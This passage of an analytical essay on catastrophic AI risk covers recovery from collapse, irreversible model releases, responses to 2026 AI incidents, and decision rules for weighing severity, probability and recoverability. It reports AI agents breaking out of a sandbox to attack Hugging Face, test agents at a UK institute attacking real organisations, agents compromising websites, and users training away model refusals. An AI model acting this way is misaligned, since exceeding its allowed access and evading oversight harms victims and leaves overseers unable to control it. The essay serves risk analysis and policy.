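An AI that had to do so much in the physical world would also take time, and people could detect and stop it before the damage became irreversible, according to an account of the study in Nature that the Romanian news agency Mediafax summarises. This argument is most convincing for the gases. An AI that secretly made 10 million tonnes a year would need 30 years to make 300 million. Scientists have detected far smaller emissions. In 2018 they reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase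 to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

But scientists took about six years to notice and report that increase, and an AI that stored its gases and released them all at once would leave nothing in the air to measure before the release. Inspectors would have to find the factories instead. The argument from time is much weaker for a pathogen that spreads around the world in weeks, where the slow part is preparing it in a laboratory.

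*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the study's conclusion vastly overconfident because it leaves out much of why leading AI scientists fear extinction, including their arguments about losing control of AI. The study's method can indeed miss threats, because three people looked for ways to kill everyone with three known dangers, and a machine much cleverer than they are might find another. Vermeer answers, as Mediafax also reports, that some predictions of doom rest on so many untestable assumptions that they resemble faith more than science.

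Researchers can test parts of the case before a catastrophe happens. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Evaluators can measure all of these abilities, as well as how long a power station and a data centre keep running when no person enters them. If these facilities fail within a few weeks, an AI that killed nearly everyone would soon stop working too. If robots could repair them indefinitely, the most reassuring obstacle RAND identified would be gone.

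### Collapse with survivors

RAND's team warned that a collapse could lead to extinction even if enough people survived to rebuild, because a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Cities have often recovered from severe damage. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that the typical Japanese city bombed in the Second World War regained its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years. But Japan still had farms, a government and American aid. Recovery took much longer when whole societies fell apart. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, the Greeks went without writing for about 400 years. They regained it by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who had kept their writing.

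Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such neighbours, though stored supplies could partly make up for this. In 2015 scientists who had lost access to a seed bank near Aleppo during Syria's civil war withdrew duplicate seeds from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway and regrew the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. That worked because aircraft, laboratories and trained staff still existed elsewhere. Survivors would also inherit books explaining modern technology and plenty of scrap metal, which the first industrial societies lacked, but much less coal and oil would remain near the surface.

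*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses up some every year. When the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, the civilisation collapses, loses part of its technology and lies dormant for some decades before starting again with a fraction of its original resources.

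In the scenario "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian society starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year. Without random disasters, it collapses after about 333 years. After 40 dormant years it restarts with 15% of its original stock, or 60 units, and collapses again 50 years later. If it restarted with 30%, it would last 100 years. Blanco and colleagues found that this recovery fraction and the rate at which a society uses resources affected the results most.

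The model shows why saving seeds, tools and knowledge could matter so much, but not whether people would recover. Blanco and colleagues assumed plausible recovery values rather than basing them on observation. None of their futures has a recovery fraction below 10%, so a new start follows every collapse in the model.

The model also treats misaligned AI as a one-time random shock. Most disasters in the historical record were like this. Hiroshima, for example, was not bombed again while people rebuilt it. Plague, however, kept returning to England for three centuries, which helps explain why the population took so long to recover. An AI adversary could be worse, because it could look for the people who were rebuilding and change its methods when they adapted.

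AI agents can already keep attacking a target at low cost. In autumn 2026 one hacker set AI agents on more than 1,200 websites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, at a cost of about $50 each, according to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched its digital records for connected systems and reported getting in through a control panel.

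But those agents ran on a working internet and on models that other people maintained. A collapse deep enough to destroy power grids would probably shut down the AI too. In that case the history of one-off disasters would be a fair guide to recovery, but it would be a poor one if the AI kept its own electricity and computers, or took power without causing a collapse. The test of how long machines can run unattended is therefore relevant here too. Governments could also test how well people would recover, by having a region restart its grid from nothing or checking whether a district could feed itself for a year without imported fuel and fertiliser.

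### A lasting bad order

Nobody has observed a permanent tyranny, because even the oldest regime could still fall. History shows how tyrannies have ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Spain adopted a democratic constitution three years after Francisco Franco died. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners failed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

AI could block each of these ways for a regime to end. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, automated police would not refuse orders, and an AI could enforce a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. Even without such an AI, North Korea's regime has survived the deaths of two leaders. But a regime could still fail in ways that AI does not prevent or even makes more likely, such as its rulers quarrelling over who controls the machines, or the machines malfunctioning.

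People could also lose their influence gradually, without a dictator, as they hand decisions over to AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they could still reverse this if they kept real decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

An observer can check whether people still have the legal power and the skills to take back control from AI. Suppose a country lets AI run its courts. If parliament can change the rules and enough trained judges remain to take over, the loss is recoverable. If parliament still has the legal right but no judges have trained for twenty years, recovery could take decades. If the AI also decides who may stand for parliament, that legal right may be worthless.

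Anyone who waits for proof that a political order is permanent before acting will act too late. The useful evidence is which ways out of it remain, and people can gather that evidence only while they are free to look for it.

### Releases that cannot be recalled

The *weights* of a model are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about two weeks somebody had leaked them online. Meta requested that copies be taken down, but it could not remove the ones people had already saved.

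In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that safeguards on open models are weak because users can train away a model's refusals for hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most, and then publish the result. A search of Hugging Face finds some 15,000 models "uncensored" this way. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, block them, and withdraw a model.

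Casper estimates that open models trail the best private ones by about six months. In October 2026, Casper expected an open model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

Releasing an AI model can be irreversible without the harm being permanent. If a published model can exploit a certain flaw in hospital software, that ability stops being dangerous once every hospital has installed the repair, even though millions of copies of the model still exist. Biological threats are harder to fix this way, because a vaccine against one engineered virus does little against the next, and vaccinating people takes much longer than updating software. The same release could therefore threaten public health long after the cybersecurity problem has been fixed.

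The best evidence would come from testers who remove the safeguards before release and push the model as hard as an attacker would. Casper says nobody knows how far current models could help with biological or chemical weapons under that kind of pressure. After a release, researchers can measure how quickly the danger fades, for example by testing the released model every few months against the systems hospitals use.

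### Whether smaller disasters would come first, and help

Many people expect the world to avoid an unrecoverable disaster because smaller ones will frighten governments into action. Some LEAP forecasters gave this as a reason for their low estimates. The argument holds only if the small disasters come first, people understand them, and protection is in place before the large one.

Countries sometimes prepare better after suffering a disaster. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then made it legal to use unapproved tests in an emergency, and when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, laboratories were testing on a large scale within weeks. The United States had seen only two cases of MERS, both in travellers. It had access to information about South Korea's outbreak but did not act on it, and its testing in 2020 was badly delayed.

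Warnings can also have mixed effects. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. But the world's nuclear arsenal more than doubled over roughly the next two decades, and mishaps continued. The Lancet's commission counts 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

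A near miss can even make people less careful. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damaged seals in the booster rockets from other shuttle flights. Because those shuttles had come home safely, managers came to regard the damage as acceptable.

The AI incidents of 2026 are a direct test of the argument, since many people called them warnings at the time.

| Incident | When people found out | What happened next |
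|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health database, June | OpenAI discovered it in August | OpenAI told Australia on September 10, and the prime minister told the public on September 24 |
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face, July | OpenAI apparently learned about a week afterwards, when Hugging Face published an account | Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and repaired the flaws |
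| Agents in a British government test attack real organisations, July | Staff noticed unusual data leaving on July 28 | Staff contained it within about an hour |

*Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*, in The Straits Times, gives the dates for the Australian case, and *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington research centre CNAS, gives those for Hugging Face. Bailey (2026) reports in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and wrote that it was "different from anything we had handled before".

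The most telling case happened at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests dangerous models, one week after OpenAI disclosed its own escape. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. A public warning about almost the same failure had not prevented it, but the institute's monitoring limited the damage. At OpenAI, monitoring had been switched off. The Straits Times reports that it could have flagged the agent more than a day before the agent broke into Hugging Face.

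The warnings did produce a response. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behavior. The heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Harvard Gazette reports that OpenAI said it would pause training of its most advanced models. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, according to Mediafax.

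Most of this was voluntary or concerned what had already gone wrong. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and Senate talks on a law stalled within about ten weeks of the attack. Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill to make companies report such incidents, in June, before the Hugging Face attack became public.

Safety researchers and cybersecurity practitioners disagree about what went wrong, which also affects the protections people ask for. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, was wary of the phrase "rogue AI", according to The Debrief. Someone who agrees with him would want better-sealed test environments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also wants more research on making models do what people intend. Both measures would have helped at OpenAI, so the disagreement need not delay the first repairs,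 but it does make a law harder to write.

The worst disaster might also leave little time for warnings. One expert argues in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that AI could disempower and then destroy people quickly.

The 2026 record therefore supports a limited version of the argument. Small AI failures did come first, and companies and investigators reacted within weeks, but binding protections were still not in place when the next incidents happened. Casper's group wrote its study partly to shorten this delay, by working out in advance what a government should do after a first attack to prevent a second or third.

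Two measurements would help to settle how much to rely on warnings. One is the share of incidents that developers discover before the victims do. The other is how long it takes to turn a warning into a working safeguard, compared with how long a dangerous ability takes to spread. If open models gain a new ability six months after private ones and hospitals need nine months to repair their systems, then even hospitals that believe the warning and start repairs as soon as private models gain the ability will be exposed for three months.

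## How to weigh severity, probability and recoverability

If governments cannot rely on small disasters to come before large ones, they have to decide in advance which harms deserve the most effort. To do that, they need a rule for combining severity, probability and recoverability. People who accept the same estimates of all three can still rank harms differently if they use different rules.

### Three hypothetical harms

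Suppose a government faces three possible harms from AI between now and 2100. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Harm | Chance by 2100 | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty AI in hospitals | 90% | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| B: an engineered virus that doctors contain | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| C: human extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

If the government ranks the harms by expected deaths, C comes first, with 800 times as many as B. A comes last, although it is the only one of the three that will almost certainly happen.

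The estimate for C could be badly wrong without changing this order. C falls below B only if its probability is under about 1 in 800,000. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the median sceptic ended with a probability of 0.12% and the median concerned participant with 20%. With either figure, C would still rank first.

They could still disagree about what to do. Suppose that delaying advanced AI would cut C's probability by a tenth but cause 5 million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. The sceptic puts C's expected deaths at 9.6 million, so the delay would save 960,000 lives, too few to justify it. The concerned participant puts them at 1.6 billion, so the delay would save 160 million, easily enough to justify it.

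*Break-even analysis* finds the point at which the decision changes. The delay breaks even when a tenth of C's expected deaths equals 5 million, which happens at a probability of 0.625%, or 1 in 160. The two people therefore only have to agree on whether the probability is above or below that figure. They could also debate how much of the risk the delay removes. The sceptic would accept the delay if it removed at least 52% of the risk, and the concerned participant would accept it if it removed as little as 0.3%.

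The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this method when regulators know the range of possible results but not how likely each one is. For example, if a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. The method can't settle the dispute about the delay, because 0.625% lies between the two people's estimates, but it shows that they need to argue about whether the true figure is above or below 0.625%.

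### What delay and safety cost

The harm done by delaying AI depends on how much AI would help people if it went well. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligent AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by 29 days would lead to about 5 million deaths. A one-year delay would lead to 62 million, so on a simple count of lives it would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points.

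Bostrom also compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy rises when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. This figure is a cutoff for average life expectancy, and does not show that people ought to accept such a gamble. When Bostrom allows the launch to wait while safety research continues, the best delay is usually a few years. It is longest when the risk starts high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If research hardly reduces the risk, waiting gains little. All of these results count only people who are alive now.

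The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also counts only the living, and concludes that governments should spend heavily on safety. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Jones then allows for the fact that safety spending may not work very well. His rough formula for the ratio of safety spending to consumption is

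0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 1% is the risk of extinction, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size.

With the sceptic's 0.12% in place of 1%, the formula gives about 0.2% of the economy, or roughly $60 billion a year in the United States. That is probably too high for the sceptic, since Jones assumes the danger comes within a decade or so rather than at some point before 2100. The 0.01 is also Jones's own guess. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases, but not when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

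### Adding recoverability

Expected deaths leave out what happens to the survivors. One way to include them is

W = p × [S + (1 − q) × F]

where W is the weight of a harm, p its probability, S the immediate harm, q the chance of recovery, and F what people lose if the world never recovers. All the losses have to be in the same unit, such as lives.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, would kill 800 million people, and would leave a 99% chance of recovery. Its weight depends heavily on how much we value the future that would be lost without recovery.

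| F, in lives | W, in lives | Share of W from immediate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million | 100% |
| 80 billion | 16 million | 50% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 trillion | 0.0008% |

The last row uses Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Whether those people should count is a moral question, and the case for treating catastrophe as a permanent loss depends on the answer. If they count fully, the 800 million deaths hardly affect the result. By the same reasoning, a year's delay that led to 62 million deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by six in a billion.

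F can be large even for someone who cares only about people now alive. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dictator uses AI to take over the world without killing anyone, and a 30% chance that people later free themselves. If permanent tyranny would take away half of what makes life worth living for each of 8 billion people, F is equivalent to 4 billion lives and W is 28 million. That is more than three times the expected deaths from C, yet no threshold based on deaths would count the takeover. One half is a guess, but leaving tyranny out of the calculation means assuming that it does no harm.

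The formula also helps in choosing between preventing disasters and preparing for them. When F is enormous, W is close to p × (1 − q) × F, so halving the chance of failing to recover is worth as much as halving the chance of the disaster. If F is 80 billion, raising q from 99% to 99.5% halves the chance of failing to recover but cuts W by only a quarter, and if F is zero, it doesn't change W.

A very large F makes the result depend on probabilities nobody can estimate. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that B's 100,000 deaths start a decline from which the world never recovers. With F at 10<sup>16</sup>, B then counts about a hundred times as much as before. No forecaster could determine from evidence whether the right figure is one in a billion or one in a trillion. C ranks first either way, but a government could not use such figures to compare B with other disasters of similar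 size.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a *risk matrix*, a grid with levels of probability along one side and levels of severity along the other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists matrices among the common ways to combine ratings that are not exact numbers. Matrices are popular because a rater only has to choose a box.

Suppose the government scores each harm from 1 to 5 for probability and for severity, then multiplies the two scores. The five levels start at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% for probability, and at 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 1 million deaths for severity.

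| Harm | Probability score | Severity score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 |

This reverses the order by expected deaths. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the likelier harms are the smaller ones, as they are here. Ranking such harms at random would do better (Eight to Late, 2009). The paper also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because each has to judge which box an uncertain harm belongs in.

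The top level of a severity scale is a particular problem because it can group very different disasters together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* starts its top level at $100 billion in losses or 1 million deaths, and includes losses above $10 trillion. A disaster that killed 1.5 million people would therefore get the same rating as human extinction, which would kill more than 5,000 times as many. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. They left the level below ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion didn't fit into any level.

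Part of this is easy to fix. If each level is ten times the one below, users can add the scores instead of multiplying them, because adding exponents of ten multiplies the underlying numbers. The severity scale would need about ten levels to reach 8 billion deaths. A, B and C would then rank in the same order as in the expected-death calculation, but raters would need to judge whether C's chance was nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, the kind of judgement they had hoped to avoid.

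### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another rule is to ignore any risk below some small probability, which regulators call a *de minimis* risk. A cutoff saves time and keeps a risk from topping an expected-harm ranking just because someone imagined a large enough disaster. With F at 10<sup>16</sup>, a one in a trillion chance of permanent loss weighs as much as B.

But a cutoff has the same weakness as the precautionary principle in Vredenburgh's example of 100 uses of AI, because the answer depends on whether people judge small risks separately or together. C's 0.1% chance by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 74,000 each year. A regulator who ignored yearly risks below 1 in 10,000 would ignore C, but one who applied the same cutoff to the whole period would not.

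A cutoff has some intuitive support. Suppose a policy would raise the world's economic output by 0.1% but carry some risk of extinction. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, implies that the policy is worth it if the risk is small enough. Many people find this hard to accept. But the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that people cross a road to pick up a $10 note, and so accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain. If that is reasonable, rejecting the policy requires some further argument, such as that most of the people at risk never agreed to it.

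### Planning for the worst case

When nobody can estimate the probabilities, a government might choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this the *maximin* rule. If developing AI could lead to extinction and banning it could not, maximin favours the ban, whether the chance of extinction is 20% or one in a trillion.

Sunstein discusses when it is reasonable to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He starts from three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains that caution would give up, and could hardly accept the worst outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing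 about the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. AI easily meets one condition for using it, that the worst outcome is unacceptable, but few people are indifferent to what a ban would give up. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He suggests that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one policy has possible outcomes from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Under maximin, regulators would choose the first, which makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is minor.

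Critics often say that maximin assumes people are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein thinks this criticism is wrong when no probabilities can be assigned, because it assumes that they can. But he also thinks such total ignorance is rare, and that people can more often say at least that the chance lies within some range.

Stefánsson describes a rule for such cases, which is to compare policies by their worst expected results across the range of forecasts, so in effect the most pessimistic forecast determines the choice. In the hypothetical, the forecasts run from 0.12% to 20%. The worst expected result is 1.6 billion deaths without the delay and 1.445 billion with it, so the rule favours the delay.

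A less strict version also gives some weight to the optimistic end of the range. In this example, the delay is the better choice as long as the pessimistic end has a weight of at least 2.6%, because the delay saves a net 155 million lives if the pessimistic estimate is right and loses only about 4 million if the optimistic one is. This is a strong argument for the delay, provided that 20% belongs in the range. If the highest credible estimate were 0.5%, the delay would lose more lives than it saved at both ends of the range.

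Some versions of the precautionary principle forbid any action that might cause a catastrophe. In an article published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein objects that this principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Releasing a powerful biology model might help someone make a virus, while withholding it might leave scientists without a vaccine when another virus appears. A government that considers only the worst case can find one for either choice.

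### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman worried that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would miss the worst outcomes of climate change. Larger disasters are rarer, and Weitzman (2011) argued that what matters is whether their probability falls faster than their damage rises.

A 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths. If every tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster 100 times rarer, one that killed 10,000 people would add 10 expected deaths, and one that killed 100,000 would add one. Planners could then safely concentrate on the smaller disasters. But if every tenfold increase made a disaster only five times rarer, those two would add 200 and 400 expected deaths. The number added would keep doubling with each tenfold increase, up to a disaster that killed everyone. Such a distribution is fat-tailed, as is the distribution of errors made by Cooke's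 experts.

The three hypothetical harms behave like the fat-tailed case. From B to C the probability falls a hundredfold, but the deaths rise 80,000-fold.

Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that when past evidence cannot rule out extreme damage, the uncertainty itself fattens the tail of the probability distribution, making extreme outcomes more probable. His "dismal theorem" holds that under certain conditions the expected loss has no limit, so cost-benefit analysis no longer works. The first part of this argument seems to fit AI even better than the climate, since there is no physical record to limit estimates of how badly a new kind of machine could behave.

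Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the conditions for an unlimited loss are rare. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports one of his objections, that the theorem implies the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. At that rate, preventing a certain strike would be worth more than $100 trillion for each person alive.

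The loss of life from C can't exceed the roughly 8 billion people now living, so its expected harm is large but finite, and cost-benefit analysis still works. The problem returns if F has no limit, though the philosopher John Broome, whom Stefánsson cites, doubts that it could be unlimited for a finite species on a finite planet. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policymakers should consider. The same is true of some disputes about AI. People who refuse to discuss extinction and people who discuss little else may differ over which scenarios belong in the calculation.

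### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible choice should face a higher bar than a reversible one when the decision can wait until people know more. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it later, but if they log it and then discover that it was more valuable standing, they cannot put it back. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, called its *option value*.

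Deciding when to publish a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose a company expects that publishing now would bring society $3 billion in benefits and that waiting a year would bring $2.7 billion. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the model would enable attacks costing $20 billion.

- If the company publishes now, the expected result is 3 − 0.1 × 20, or $1 billion.
- If it never publishes, the result is zero.
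- If it spends the year testing, and the tests reliably show whether the model is dangerous, it publishes only in the safe case. The expected result is 0.9 × 2.7, or $2.43 billion.

A company that compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish. Waiting is better by $1.43 billion, even though it delays the benefits.

This depends on learning something during the year. If the tests revealed nothing, the company would face the same gamble with smaller benefits, and waiting would be worth only $0.7 billion. Fisher listed three conditions for option value, which are uncertainty about costs and benefits, some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and an irreversible choice. A pause in AI development with no plan for testing or research would fail the second condition.

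Sunstein adds that both choices may be irreversible. Cutting greenhouse gases might lead countries to build nuclear plants that carry permanent risks. With AI, a year's delay could mean that patients die whom a new drug would have saved. And if a rival company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, the first company has given up a year of benefits without preserving the option it waited to keep. Option value is therefore most useful when one company or government controls the release, or when several of them agree to wait.

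### Thresholds of disaster

Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun. Road accidents there killed 552 people in 2010, and the country treated the falling toll as good news. Stefánsson uses this contrast to introduce several philosophical accounts of catastrophe.

The philosopher Martin Peterson defines an outcome as catastrophic for a person or group if it is worse than some threshold on their own scale of value. The threshold depends on who is choosing. If all of B's 100,000 deaths happened in Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, B would be a catastrophe for Iceland, but it might not be one for humanity. A small country and a large one could therefore both be reasonable and still disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

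Turning the threshold into a decision rule is much harder. Suppose a government's first priority is always to minimise the chance of passing 1 million deaths. One policy carries a 0.1% chance of 1,000,001 deaths, and another a 90% chance of 999,999. The government would have to choose the second policy, although its expected death toll is about 900 times as high. Peterson proved that special aversion to catastrophes defined in this way violates principles of rational choice that are weaker than those of expected utility theory. Rejecting expected utility theory is therefore not enough to avoid the problem.

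The decision theorist Ralph Keeney compared risks with the same expected number of deaths, and considered a one in a million chance of a million deaths more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson gives the example of a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob. Under one policy, exactly one of them will die. Under another, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. The second policy gives Ann and Bob equal outcomes, but it could leave the village without a doctor.

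The formula for W needs no special rule for this case. Each policy has one expected death. If the village can cope with one doctor, the first policy has a weight of 1. The second has a weight of 0.5 × [2 + (1 − q) × F], or 1 + 0.5 × (1 − q) × F, where q is the chance of attracting a new doctor and F is what the village loses without one. So concentrated deaths are worse than scattered ones to the extent that they make recovery harder. That seems a better reason to fear them than their number alone, though it leaves out the grief and shock of a sudden disaster.

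### Which harm each rule puts first

Applied to the same three harms, the rules give quite different orders.

| Rule | Order of priority |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths | C, B, A |
| W, with future generations in F | C, B, A, with C much further ahead |
| Risk matrix with multiplied scores | A, B, C |
| Expected deaths, ignoring any risk below 1% | B, A |
| Avoid the worst case | C |
| Minimise the chance of passing 50 deaths | A, B, C |
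| Minimise the chance of passing 50,000 deaths | B, C |
| Minimise the chance of passing 1 million deaths | C |

The last three rows use the same rule with different thresholds, and each puts a different harm first. A government that set its spending priorities by the 50-death threshold in SB 53 would therefore work mainly on A, though the law does not require this.

A government also has to ask what its money can change. Suppose $1 billion would improve hospital software enough to save 1,500 lives. Spending it on C would do as much good if it cut the risk of extinction by about one part in 5,000. Nobody could check whether such a small reduction had happened, but auditors could count the hospital deaths. Because a government learns from the projects it can measure, it has reason to fund some work on A even if it ranks C far higher.

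In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explained why Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. Tsimerman thinks that an international treaty to slow AI would do far more than mathematicians can, but that the problem needs all the help it can get. Gowers wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

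The calculation is right if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. For the concerned participant, that means lowering the risk from 20% to 19.9%, which a good research programme might conceivably do. The sceptic puts the total risk at 0.12%, so mathematicians would have to remove more than 80% of it. If 0.1% instead means a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected saving is 1.6 million lives on the concerned participant's estimate and 9,600 on the sceptic's. Even 9,600 lives would justify a small research institute. But the figure of eight million assumes that mathematicians succeed, and Gowers gave no evidence that they can. He also said he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

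### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Putting C first could have a downside that none of these rules includes, if people who hear about extinction stop caring about harms like A. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for this distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, or how likely and serious those harms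 would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

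The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public indifferent to bias or job losses. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a handful of headlines, and readers can care about one harm without giving up their concern about another. Legislators have limited time for hearings and research funders have fixed budgets, so both can neglect present harms while still caring about them. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to track how hearings and grants changed as warnings of extinction became more common.

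## How a group can agree on a definition it can act on

A legislature with time for one hearing on AI has to choose whether to spend it on faulty hospital software or engineered viruses. To choose openly, its members need a shared idea of which harms are catastrophic and what they would do about them. In 2025 and 2026, expert panels, citizens' assemblies and diplomats tried to agree on at least part of this.

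### Three rounds and 24 risks

A Delphi study puts the same questions to experts several times and shows them each other's anonymous answers in between. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and repetition lets people correct answers based on a misreading of the question. Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues used this method for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. In the first round, the experts gave ratings and could add reasons. In the next two, they saw charts of the group's ratings and the unsigned reasons, and could revise their own answers.

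The 24 risks came from a catalogue at MIT that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

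The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the research group MIT FutureTech lists them all. Three of them show how it works.

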